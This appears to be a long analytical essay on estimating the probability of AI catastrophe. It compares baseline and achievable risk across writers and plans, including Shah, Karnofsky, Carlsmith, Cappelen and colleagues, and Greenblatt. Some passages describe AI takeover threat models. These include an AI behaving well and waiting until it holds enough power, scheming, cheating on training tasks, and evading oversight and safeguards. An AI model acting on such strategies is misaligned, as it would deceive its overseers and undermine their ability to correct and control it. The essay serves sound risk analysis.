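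Another of Dynomight's examples, closer to AI policy, is a market on the risk of nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of American and Russian forces shooting at each other, but also what the order suggested about Trump's mood and what else he might do. The price would therefore combine the effect of the order with what it revealed about Trump. A forecast of AI risk given an emergency treaty would have the same flaw, because the treaty would be evidence about what its signatories had seen.

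*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, gives an example of two events with a common cause. In the example, whether Kim Jong-Un was still in power in North Korea affected both Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the presidency and the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. Market prices implied a one-in-three risk of an attack if she won, but the link between the two events was entirely due to whether Kim was still in power.

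Hanson accepts the distinction. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he wrote that a decision requires estimates of what each option would cause, while decision markets estimate outcomes conditional on each option being chosen. He added that selection can make the two differ. He and Dynomight disagree about how serious this problem is.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem, according to Dynomight. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bid on contracts that pay out on heads. The organisers then flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund all bets on the other. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for coin B, because if others discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. A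 user of the prediction site Manifold set up this market, and *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders soon pushed coin B's price to 90%.

One of Dynomight's readers replied that the distortion mainly affects options that seem unlikely to win. Once a bid might cause the flip, a trader can't count on a refund and has to consider the coin's chances. If so, markets might still choose the best option even if some of their prices were wrong. The Manifold result counts against this, although it was only one market. A safety programme that went ahead only after promising early results would get an overly optimistic conditional forecast for the same reason as coin B.

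Hanson lists several remedies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Organisers can announce the timing of a decision just before making it and let insiders trade, so that traders needn't worry about the decision reflecting information they don't have. They can also use prices conditional on the decision being made at random. Theoretical work supports randomisation. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), a fixed rule such as "choose the action with the best forecast" does not always reward traders for honesty, but a rule that gives every action some chance of being chosen can, if the payoffs account for those chances.

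These remedies are of limited use for P(doom). No government will decide at random whether to launch a worldwide safety programme, and there would be only one result to observe if it did. Estimates of the achievable reduction have to come from arguments about how the programme would work, supported by evidence about its parts. People who ask for such estimates can at least tell forecasters to suppose that the programme begins for a reason unrelated to the danger, such as an election decided on other issues.

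Not everyone agrees that decisions should rest on causal probabilities. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* credits Caspar Oesterheld with pointing out in 2017 that futarchy follows evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good a sign each would be. In the comments on Dynomight's post, Hanson declined to say which kind of probability is right for decisions, claiming only that traders and decision-makers should use the same kind. The disagreement matters less in the example of the hard and easy problems if the government already knows which problem it faces. If the problem is hard, the risk is 40% with the programme and 60% without it, so both kinds of probability favour going ahead.

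### Difficulty and competence

That suggests splitting P(doom) first by how difficult the problem is. The post on Yudkowsky's thread does this by separating how hard it is to navigate superintelligence from how competently humanity will do it. The participant who compares strategies by the risk each would leave goes further and makes separate estimates for different underlying facts about misalignment.

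In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this idea more precise. He calls the technical facts that determine how hard the problem is the "problem profile". They include which training methods lead to scheming, where an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own, and how much performance developers lose by keeping an AI system's reasoning readable to humans. These facts are outside human control, and nobody yet knows what they are. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles that civilisation would handle without losing control, and Carlsmith considers it much more "up to us". To get the overall chance of avoiding failure, he multiplies the probability of each problem profile by the chance of avoiding failure given that profile, and adds the results.

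The same method gives the correct total for the hard and easy problems above. If the problem is hard, overall risk is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40%, or 44%. If it is easy, overall risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5%, or 9%. The average is 26.5%. Because the method compares futures with and without the programme at the same level of difficulty, the alarming evidence no longer makes the programme look harmful. This works fully only if difficulty is the sole common cause. If cooperative governments are both more likely to start the programme and better at everything else, the comparison must also account for how cooperative they are.

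Difficulty and competence don't correspond neatly to R0 and R1. The baseline depends on both the difficulty of the problem and the competence that developers and governments would show anyway. Two people could share a baseline of 38% even if one expects a hard problem and careful companies while the other expects an easy problem and reckless companies. They would probably disagree about whether basic regulation would help. Competence also affects both q and R1, because it includes whether people attempt the programme and how well they carry it out.

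Carlsmith divides competence into three abilities: developing more capable AI systems safely, measuring and forecasting their risks, and holding back development when safety requires it. In his model, humanity can succeed by avoiding loss of control while still getting the main benefits of superintelligence, or by giving up some of those benefits to avoid losing control. A permanent halt might produce a very low R1, but by Carlsmith's standard it would succeed only by giving up benefits.

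He describes the goal as raising competence on the margin, wherever the expected value is highest, rather than guaranteeing safety however hard the problem turns out to be. Someone who insists on provably safe AI systems may neglect ordinary measures that are easier to carry out and would still reduce the risk. But he doesn't want to give up on the hard cases. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and it troubles him that so many approaches amount to a plan to die if it is.

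Carlsmith sometimes puts all problem profiles on a single scale from easy to hard, and acknowledges that this has a drawback. Investing heavily in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, could work well on one problem and badly on another that is equally hard. A person's views about difficulty therefore can't replace separate estimates of R0 and R1 for each programme. Those views are more useful for explaining why two people's estimates differ.

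### Effort can change which failures remain

A programme can also change the kinds of catastrophe that happen. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide existential risk into two parts. One begins with a civilisation-scale catastrophe from which humanity fails to recover, and the other reaches a permanent loss without any such catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment. In their notation,

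P(E) = p_cat × (1 − Q_cat) + P(E without the catastrophe).

E is extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. The probability of the catastrophe is p_cat, and the probability of avoiding all three outcomes if it happens is Q_cat. The equation is true by definition, and the paper gives no estimates for its terms.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that Q_cat can fall even when a programme makes the world safer. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a milder catastrophe, which becomes existential one time in ten, and a 10% chance of a severe one, which becomes existential eight times in ten. The two never happen together. There is also a 5% chance of gradual disempowerment with no catastrophe. A programme prevents three-quarters of the milder catastrophes and none of the severe ones.

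| | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Milder catastrophe | 20% | 5% |
| Severe catastrophe | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of avoiding permanent loss after a catastrophe | 67% | 43% |
| Existential risk through catastrophe | 10% | 8.5% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| Total existential risk | 15% | 13.5% |

The programme makes recovery no harder from either kind of catastrophe, but the chance of avoiding permanent loss after a catastrophe still falls from 67% to 43%. This is because the programme prevents many of the recoverable catastrophes, so those that remain are worse on average. It halves the chance of a catastrophe but lowers existential risk by only a tenth, so counting the catastrophes prevented would exaggerate its value.

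Counting only sudden takeovers in R1 can lead to the opposite mistake. If the programme relied so heavily on AI systems to watch other AI systems that the risk of gradual disempowerment rose from 5% to 7%, total risk would be 15.5%, slightly higher than without the programme. R1 would leave out that increase. R0 and R1 therefore need to cover the same full set of outcomes.

Sienicki and Sienicki propose testing smaller steps that researchers can observe, such as how often people detect dangerous behaviour in time, how often they then stop it, and how often essential services recover from a disruption. They caution that a good result after an intervention doesn't prove that the intervention prevented harm, and that recovery from a local incident doesn't directly measure recovery from a global one. Such tests could still narrow the range of reasonable estimates for R1 if the people using them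 explain why the results should carry over to more capable AI systems.

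## How likely is survival if no further effort is made?

Estimates of baseline survival (one minus the baseline risk) range from close to zero to about 90%, partly because people interpret "no further effort" differently.

### Readings of "no further effort"

The table gives four possible readings, with the baseline risk that an imaginary speaker might assign under each.

| Reading | What continues | Baseline risk |
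|---|---|---|
| All safety work stops | Nothing aimed at safety, not even the monitoring that companies already do | 40% |
| Firms do only what profit and law require | Repairs to faults that customers, courts or regulators would notice | 25% |
| One community stops its extra work | Everyone else's safety work, and whatever the community has already published | 15% |
| Effort stays at today's level | Present staff and budgets, without growth | 10% |

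If this speaker thinks a strong programme would lower the risk to 5%, the achievable reduction is 35 percentage points on the first reading and only 5 on the last.

It's hard to picture all safety work stopping, because much of it also makes products usable. A chatbot that wasn't trained to follow instructions, for instance, would be hard to sell. Companies would continue that kind of work to make money and comply with the law, but those reasons wouldn't sustain all safety work. Google DeepMind has long had a team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. Rohin Shah, who now leads the team, told podcast host Rob Wiblin that the company did not need to spend money on that work.

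If one community stopped its work, the effect would depend on how much of that work other researchers took over. If the baseline instead holds effort at today's level, it depends on when the estimate is made, because the level in 2019 was different from the level in 2026. A fixed safety budget also covers a shrinking share of AI work if total AI spending keeps growing.

None of these readings specifies whether the baseline includes people's reactions to new evidence. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident in 2030 and companies spend the next year making their systems safer. That work could count as further effort, which the baseline excludes, or as the normal behaviour of people who want to stay alive. Most of the optimism about the baseline depends on including such work in it.

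### Rohin Shah's 90%

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, interviewed Shah in August 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. The interviewers asked how likely things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that." Shah said it felt like 80 to 90%, then that it felt more like 90%, though he thought that was far too confident for something nobody can predict (*Conversation with Rohin Shah*, 2019).

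In the scenario he described later in the interview, the AI safety field vanishes, but its past work remains, and so do conscientious AI researchers outside it. He was considering only AI systems that pursue their own goals against people's wishes. The other 10–20% therefore leaves out misuse, and he thought it entirely possible that people would slowly lose control of the future without any AI system deceiving them.

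His most important reason was that he expected progress to be gradual. If AI systems improve gradually, they should fail in minor ways before they can fail in a way that kills everyone. He expected researchers to learn from those failures and correct the cause rather than hide the symptom. His example was unfair treatment by AI systems, which led to much research once someone noticed it. He also thought rival developers would take few risks for a small lead, because extinction would kill them too.

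This argument depends on early failures being visible. Shah thought an AI system could hardly cause extinction without deceiving people, and said he would be very surprised if researchers had never caught an earlier system trying to deceive them. But a system that was good enough at deception might not get caught. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, suggests that an AI system's best strategy might be to do nothing wrong and wait while people put it in charge of more and more.

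Shah's confidence that researchers would fix the causes of faults is probably the weakest part of his case. A reader of his Alignment Newsletter objected that people in machine learning tend to apply random fixes until something seems to work. Shah wrote there that he would worry more if the risk was real and people still disagreed about it when powerful AI arrived. Karnofsky describes a similar disagreement in the industry in 2025. He thinks many of those building AI don't believe in the risks and don't want to slow down. He suspects some would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world in return for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history.

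Shah also expected AI systems to become easier to understand as they grew more capable. Image classifiers in 2019 had learned some odd concepts, and he joked about one having a "lemon tennis balls" detector. He thought more capable systems would use concepts that people also find useful, such as causes, desires and deception, at least until they were far more intelligent than we are. Researchers might then find the part of a system that recognises deception. He admitted this was mostly intuition. An honest AI system also needs a concept of deception to understand people, so finding that concept wouldn't show what the system intends to do.

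Shah's optimism depends heavily on there being no sudden jump in AI capability. Without being asked about one, he said that if AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at about 70%, perhaps more. He trusted this number even less than his others. If both of his answers assume the same effort, his overall risk of 10% implies at most a 14% chance of such a jump, even if there is no risk without one. A reader who thinks a jump is as likely as not would get a baseline risk of at least 35% from Shah's 70% figure.

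### How the claim changed

Shah's estimate has circulated in several versions, which differ in what humanity has to avoid and in whose work is missing.

| Version | What humanity avoids | Whose work is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The interview question | Things not going well | "Us", doing safety research or something like it |
| Shah's explanation later in the interview | AI systems pursuing goals of their own, with disastrous results | The AI safety field, although its past work remains |
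| AI Impacts' summary | Extinction caused by AI systems working against people | Current longtermists |
| Shah's newsletter, about five months later | Existential catastrophe from AI | Longtermists |

Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future, and many people then working on AI safety were longtermists. Some of the people Shah expected to fix faults had no connection with longtermism, so "no longtermist effort" is very different from "no safety effort". The newsletter's wording also covers outcomes he had set aside in the interview, such as a permanent loss of human control without extinction.

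Shah preferred AI Impacts' version to the original question. He also advised against taking the number too seriously, saying that at another time of day he might have answered 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%. The changes in wording matter more than that uncertainty, because a reader who sees only that AI will be safe "without additional intervention" could easily conclude that Shah thought everyone could stop working on the problem.

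Paul Christiano gave AI Impacts a similar estimate, which Shah summarised in the same newsletter. Christiano thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could halve the loss. His 2023 guess for a world where no one tries to prevent takeover was 50%. He may have become more worried, but the 2023 guess also excludes everyone's efforts, not just those of longtermists.

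Christiano's 10% is a share of the future's value, not a probability of catastrophe. He reasoned partly that few things can each destroy 10% of that value, because otherwise there would be little left to lose. One reader compared this to falling from a 90-storey building. Most of the value of the faller's future lies in the unlikely cases where a net catches them, but that doesn't make a net likely. Knowing where most of the value lies can help someone decide what to do, but it gives them no reason to expect to survive.

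### Shah's view in 2025

In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Shah still thought catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals disastrously different from the ones people intended, was plausible but unlikely. He said he had seen no compelling argument that this happens by default, although several arguments make it plausible enough to justify a lot of work on prevention.

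One of those arguments is that developers might accidentally teach AI systems to deceive them. Shah agreed that this could easily happen, but he expected companies to train AI systems on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. He thought this would naturally produce a system that cheats to get a high score at the end of the week, whereas taking over the world would only make sense for a system with much longer-term goals. He granted that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones, but he did not expect it to.

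He took little comfort from how well the models of that time seemed to behave. He had originally worried that it would be hard to check a superhuman system whose reasoning people can't follow, and he didn't think those models were capable enough to pose that problem. He also accepted that an AI system might behave well until it had enough power to succeed, so safety methods would have to keep working past that point. He hopes researchers can study many of the underlying difficulties before then.

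Shah's 90% in 2019 was for an imagined world in which the safety field had vanished. In 2025 he and Wiblin were discussing whether companies' ordinary methods would work with people like Shah still employed to improve them, so his later view isn't an update of the 90%. Someone could be confident in those methods and still think the risk would be much higher if those people stopped working on them. Shah also expects governance to fall behind if AI starts to speed up its own development, so a low risk of misalignment doesn't imply a low overall risk.

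He still expects AI to progress fairly smoothly for a given amount of computing power and labour. But if AI systems supplied much of the labour, several years' progress might take far less than a year. People would then have less time to notice and correct faults, even without the kind of sudden jump he had in mind in 2019.

### Karnofsky's even odds

In 2023 Karnofsky argued that humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He called this outcome "success without dignity," meaning that people might put up a terrible fight and survive anyway. The phrase was a reply to Yudkowsky's *Death with Dignity*, whose message, as Karnofsky describes it, was that humanity is doomed but should at least put up a good fight.

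He imagines two phases. In the first, AI systems have roughly human abilities. Their goals aren't exactly what their developers intended, but most aren't trying to take over, and any that tried would probably fail. With fairly simple safeguards, companies get a lot of useful work out of these systems, much as employers do with imperfect people. Because companies can run many copies at high speed, they might get the equivalent of millions of years of human work in a few months. Some of that work would go into controlling more capable systems, measuring the danger and enforcing agreements between rivals. The second phase begins when AI becomes far more intelligent than people, who by then have much better tools for dealing with it.

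By July 2025 Karnofsky had become more pessimistic about the world's response, which he rated close to zero out of ten, but more hopeful about the technology. Researchers had already had more than two years to study systems that were capable enough to be informative but not to take over, although earlier writers had expected AI to pass almost immediately from the level of an unintelligent person to that of a genius and beyond. He thought this time left researchers much better prepared.

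The written summary of the 80,000 Hours interview puts his odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if humanity remains reckless. In the interview itself he sounded slightly more hopeful, saying that "we'll probably get a happy ending even if we do a horrible job." He added that the world was taking far more risk than it should, but that being irresponsible is different from being doomed.

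Wiblin pointed out that humanity has to survive each of several dangers, including misaligned AI, misuse, and attempts by people to seize power. Karnofsky replied that cooperative AI systems could help with all of them, and that he didn't think any particular one was likely to end civilisation. But several unlikely catastrophes can still add up to a large risk. If four independent dangers each had a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding all four catastrophes would be 0.85⁴, or about 52%.

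Karnofsky's reckless world still includes some safety work. Its useful human-level systems depend on companies taking at least modest precautions, and he would presumably give worse odds if they took none. Anthropic might gain if people believed him, and he has a large financial stake in the company because his wife co-founded it. Readers can easily check his argument for themselves, but his 50% estimate is harder to check without relying on his judgement.

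### The claim that present methods would kill everyone

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and knowledge at all like today's, everyone on Earth will almost certainly die. Developers make a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, not by writing its goals by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different sets of goals could produce that behaviour, and they expect the goals that result to be incompatible with human survival. They also don't think humanity would get a second attempt.

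This claim is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence in that way, so the baseline risk also depends on how likely that is without further effort to prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to build superintelligence unless governments stop them, so their estimate of baseline survival must be close to zero.

Shah agrees that their case makes misaligned goals plausible, but he doesn't see how it makes them extremely likely. Karnofsky suspects that Yudkowsky doesn't distinguish enough between an AI system with some unwanted goals and one that is determined to take over. He says most people do useful, peaceful work despite having plenty of selfish and ugly drives. Natural selection also favored whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants over a whole lifetime, which he considers far more likely to create a desire for power than training a system to finish coding tasks.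 Humans did take over the planet, however, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

Another objection is that developers won't use present methods, because methods keep changing. Shah gave an example in the December interview. A few years earlier, many researchers had wanted AI systems to learn from as many AI safety papers as possible, so that the systems could help with the research. By 2025 the prevailing view had moved toward removing such material, partly so that a misaligned system would know less about the safeguards it had to evade.

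New methods aren't necessarily safer, though. Karnofsky used to expect companies to train AI systems by giving them an open-ended task, such as making money by any means, and rewarding the result. He still finds this kind of training the most persuasive reason to expect AI systems that seek power. In July 2025 he thought companies were getting further than he had expected with short, well-defined tasks, but that they might turn to open-ended ones later.

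The objection is also weaker for the baseline than for overall risk. If work on safety stopped, companies would keep finding better ways to make AI capable, while their methods for controlling it might remain close to today's. Yudkowsky and Soares warn about roughly that combination. So someone who rejects their claim as a forecast could still take it seriously as an account of what would happen without further effort.

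### Four routes to survival

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suppose that AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it, and ask what could. Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics welcomed this as a reversal of the usual debate, in which people assume that humanity will survive and ask what could go wrong. The table lists the four main routes to survival and the effort each would take.

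| Route | How humanity survives | Deliberate effort |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Almost none |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make it so | A worldwide ban that lasts |
| Alignment | Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Perhaps little, if such goals arise by default; otherwise research, and possibly treating AI systems well |
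| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity | A great deal, for as long as such systems exist |

Destruction here includes extinction, near-extinction, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. A world where AI systems hold political power but leave people largely free to run their own lives would count as an AI takeover, but not as destruction. The period considered is a few thousand years.

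Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail, so

P(destruction) = (1 − s1) × (1 − s2) × (1 − s3) × (1 − s4),

where each s is the chance that a route succeeds, given that the ones before it have failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where a single head saves everyone. The condition on each s is important. If a ban has failed, governments are probably bad at cooperating, and that could make oversight less likely to work too. Someone who estimated each route separately and then multiplied the results would miss this.

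The next table gives five of their examples. The last column shows the result if bans and oversight both fail without further effort, while the chances of the other two routes stay the same.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction | Destruction if bans and oversight fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
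| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 45% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 76% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

The figures in the "Destruction" column are overall risks, because they include the effects of bans and oversight that people would have to work for. The last column is closer to a baseline but still rough, since companies would probably do some oversight for commercial reasons, and alignment would become less likely if research on it stopped. Without bans and oversight, the moderate optimist's risk is four times as high, at 25%. It would rise to 37.5% if stopping alignment research also halved the chance of alignment.

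Because the failure chances multiply, ordinary disagreements about each route can lead to large disagreements about the total risk. The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although the optimist's estimate of the chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. Someone who gives every route between a 5% and 25% chance of success would estimate the total risk at between 32% and 81%.

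Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is significant, at least 5%. They consider the strong optimist unreasonable because each route to survival faces its own serious challenge. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity. That leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives, in which case alignment and oversight must succeed more than 75% of the time to keep the total risk below 5%.

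Rory Svarc asks in a reply whether their arguments are strong enough to rule out such high confidence in each route. This is a fair question because showing that a route could fail doesn't show that it probably will. An optimist also doesn't need to be confident about all four. Someone who gives alignment a 90% chance of success and each of the other routes 50% would put the risk at only 1.25%. The dispute is then about whether 90% for alignment is reasonable, and Shah's 2019 estimate suggests that at least one specialist would have thought so.

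But Shah was thinking about the arrival of powerful AI, not the next few thousand years. In their response to Svarc, Cappelen and colleagues stress that an alignment failure at any time in that period would count. The longer period matters especially for oversight. If the chance of a fatal lapse were 0.1% each year, the chance of at least one in a thousand years would be about 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could maintain such a standard, because developers would keep using any safety they achieved as a reason to build more powerful systems.

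The method can also overstate the risk if the list of routes is incomplete. Cappelen and colleagues mention a few unusual possibilities, including repeated good luck and a lasting stalemate between rival AI systems, and classify most of them under alignment or oversight. An additional route with a 20% chance of success would reduce every total in the table by a fifth, but the pessimist's total would still be high.

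Some safety work may make survival less likely. In one example from Cappelen and colleagues, an AI system in 2030 can destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. With no disaster to alarm them, governments don't ban further development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Losing the city might have led to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing one saves lives and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. They would rather see more work on turning accidents and near misses into support for a ban. If their example is realistic, though, stopping all safety work wouldn't necessarily produce the highest baseline risk.

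## How far could sustained effort lower the risk?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the risk of AI takeover at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent it, and at 7% if countries cooperate on safety for about ten years. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out five levels of effort, each needing less political will than the one before.

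| Plan | Who acts | What they have to work with |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, during which AI advances slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | A lead of 1–3 years to spend on safety |
| C | The leading AI company | Its own lead of 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of the company's computing power |
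| E | Almost nobody | Nothing set aside, so the priority is to build political will |

Under Plans C and D, people don't have time to solve the whole problem themselves, so they aim to hand off the remaining safety work to AI systems that seem trustworthy enough to finish it. Greenblatt expects the handoff under Plan C to be fast and possibly "janky." According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a company should also keep part of its lead in reserve, because the AI systems that take over will need time to proceed safely.

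Plan E is close to a baseline in which companies do only what profit and law require. If we treat it as the baseline, effort could lower the risk by 68 percentage points. Assuming that Plan A never causes a takeover that Plan E would have avoided, Greenblatt's two figures imply a 25% chance that things go well with hardly any effort, a 7% chance that even Plan A fails, and a 68% chance that the outcome depends on what people do. In 2019, Shah estimated a 90% chance of survival without the safety field, which meant the field could lower the risk by at most 10 percentage points.

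So sustained effort can greatly lower the risk only if alignment is moderately hard. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026) that something as drastic as Plan A is justified only if alignment is hard enough to need it and easy enough for researchers to solve before the agreement falls apart.

### The gain from each step

In July 2026, Greenblatt and five co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its main recommendation is also called Plan A, and its other plans are similar but not identical to Greenblatt's earlier ones. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under each plan. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports his estimates, which the table converts into takeover risks. The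 last column gives the range of odds that five of the authors, including Lifland and Greenblatt, put on each plan happening.

| Plan | What the United States does | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Takeover risk | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Races at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
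| C+ | Buys time with domestic regulation and measures such as export controls | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the longer lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China and makes research public | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |

Moving from Plan B to Plan A lowers the risk the most, by 22 points. Moving from a race to Plan C lowers it by 15 points, and the two steps in the middle lower it by 5 points each. Plan C takes only about five weeks longer than a race, so most of its 15 points must come from how the company uses its time and computing power. Moving to Plan A adds at least three years, as well as cooperation and openness that no other plan includes.

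Weighting each plan's risk by the plan's odds gives an overall risk. At the midpoint of each range of odds, the five plans have a combined probability of 89.5%, and the risk if one of them happens is about 61%. Other odds within the ranges give a risk between 56% and 67%. The remaining probability belongs to other paths, including an indefinite halt, for which the table has no estimate. If those paths carried no risk, the overall risk would fall from 61% to about 54%.

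This total is only a rough guide. It combines Lifland's risk estimates with five people's odds, and his estimates are medians over the different ways each plan might go, while a proper average would need means. He also assumes that the United States begins each plan in early 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, sees about an even chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, so on his view the danger may start to grow quickly before any of the plans begins.

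The step with the largest gain isn't necessarily the best one to work on. Shifting 10 points of probability from a race to Plan A would lower overall risk by 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for shifting them to Plan C. But the authors think Plan A is unlikely, and a company's managers might be three or four times easier to persuade than two rival governments. People can also make a plan safer without making it more likely. At the middle odds, cutting the risk within Plan D by 10 points would lower overall risk by almost 4 points, compared with 0.9 for the same cut within Plan A. In 2025, Greenblatt similarly advised people to concentrate mainly on Plans C and D.

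Lifland also estimated the chance of a great future. He puts it at 42% for Plan A, well below that plan's 72% chance of avoiding takeover. Plan B and Plan C+ both have a 25% chance of a great future, even though Plan B is 5 points less likely to end in takeover. In the scenario, Plan B merges the main American AI projects into one under the president's control, and the sabotage of China risks a war. Those dangers probably offset Plan B's lower takeover risk.

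### What the estimates rest on

These figures are judgements by people who have thought carefully about how each plan would unfold, not results from experiments or historical records. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his exact values, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Greenblatt has a better record than most people who make such estimates. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress. But that contest covered only one year of AI development, and nobody has yet been able to test a prediction about the effect of a ten-year treaty.

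The authors also disagree about how much risk Plan A would leave. Greenblatt's figure was 7% and Lifland's is 28%. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe and compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Some of the spread may come from differences between the 2025 and 2026 versions of Plan A, and a total catastrophe is not quite the same as a takeover. Even so, three people who worked on the same scenario differ by a factor of four on the risk that remains under their preferred plan, though they disagree much less about whether the plan would help.

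How far the plan lowers the risk depends heavily on what happens if the agreement breaks down. In the comments on Mowshowitz's post, someone speaking for the project put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50%. If Lifland agrees, his 28% for Plan A implies that the risk after a breakdown is at most 56%, even if there is no risk when the deal holds. That is well below his 75% for a race, so he must expect a failed agreement to leave the world better off than no agreement. This is plausible if several years of safety research survive the collapse. The plan also tries to prevent a faster race afterwards. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, where the rival power could destroy them if either side broke the deal.

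Mowshowitz quotes critics of the scenario who doubt that a deal is possible, because they think China would never accept a permanent second place and the United States would never give up first place. If they are right, the plan is less likely to happen, but the estimate of what it would achieve doesn't change. Another of his readers thinks people would lose control of AI even under the plan, no matter how strict the regulation, because it allows millions of systems as capable as top human experts to operate for years before anyone builds superintelligence. The project replied mainly that a secret programme would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, and roughly a 10% chance of reaching expert level undetected by 2040. This addresses the worry about cheating better than the worry about the permitted systems, which would have to be trustworthy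 or well guarded for the whole period.

### Does partial success help?

In 2023, Karnofsky described four lines of work that could reduce AI risk: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful AI company that is more careful than its rivals, and security against the theft of AI models. He thought each would help a little if it partly succeeded, and most could help a great deal if they succeeded fully, even if people neglected the others. He prefers to call this a playbook rather than a plan. He thinks people need a plan when failure is almost certain unless several unusual things all happen, as when starting a company, and he doesn't think AI risk is like that.

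Karnofsky's case for standards shows how partial success might work. A few leading companies might promise not to release a system with certain dangerous abilities until outside experts have checked it. The promise would be voluntary, and a company could evade it by choosing a lenient auditor. He thinks it would still make recklessness more damaging to a company's reputation and staff morale, and would create a group of experienced auditors whom governments could later hire. Imperfect security can also help. If stealing a model took a hostile government several months, a careful developer might use those months for safety work. Karnofsky was least sure about supporting a careful AI company, which he called the play with the greatest potential for harm, because its leaders can always find a reason to move faster.

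Others think little short of a halt would help. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who admitted to having only skimmed the scenario, put the chance of extinction or loss of human control at 98% if the main AI companies continue in anything like their present way. On that view, regulating AI research without stopping it would lower the risk very little. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher favour a strategy called "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the ability to stop dangerous AI development and then use it. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets their report as preferring this strategy because it depends on the fewest conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares also want a halt, because they expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone.

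Part of the disagreement is about whether one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 20% chance of building a system that destroys humanity, for a total risk of about 89%. Making one company perfectly safe lowers the total only to 87%, and making five perfectly safe still leaves 67%. A halt that covered all ten would remove the risk. Karnofsky would reject the assumption that the companies are independent. He hopes that careful developers will use their own AI systems to find and stop dangerous ones, so each company that becomes safer would also reduce the danger from the rest. If he is wrong about that, partial success is worth much less than he thinks. But common standards could still help. If they halved the risk at all ten companies, the total would fall from 89% to 65%.

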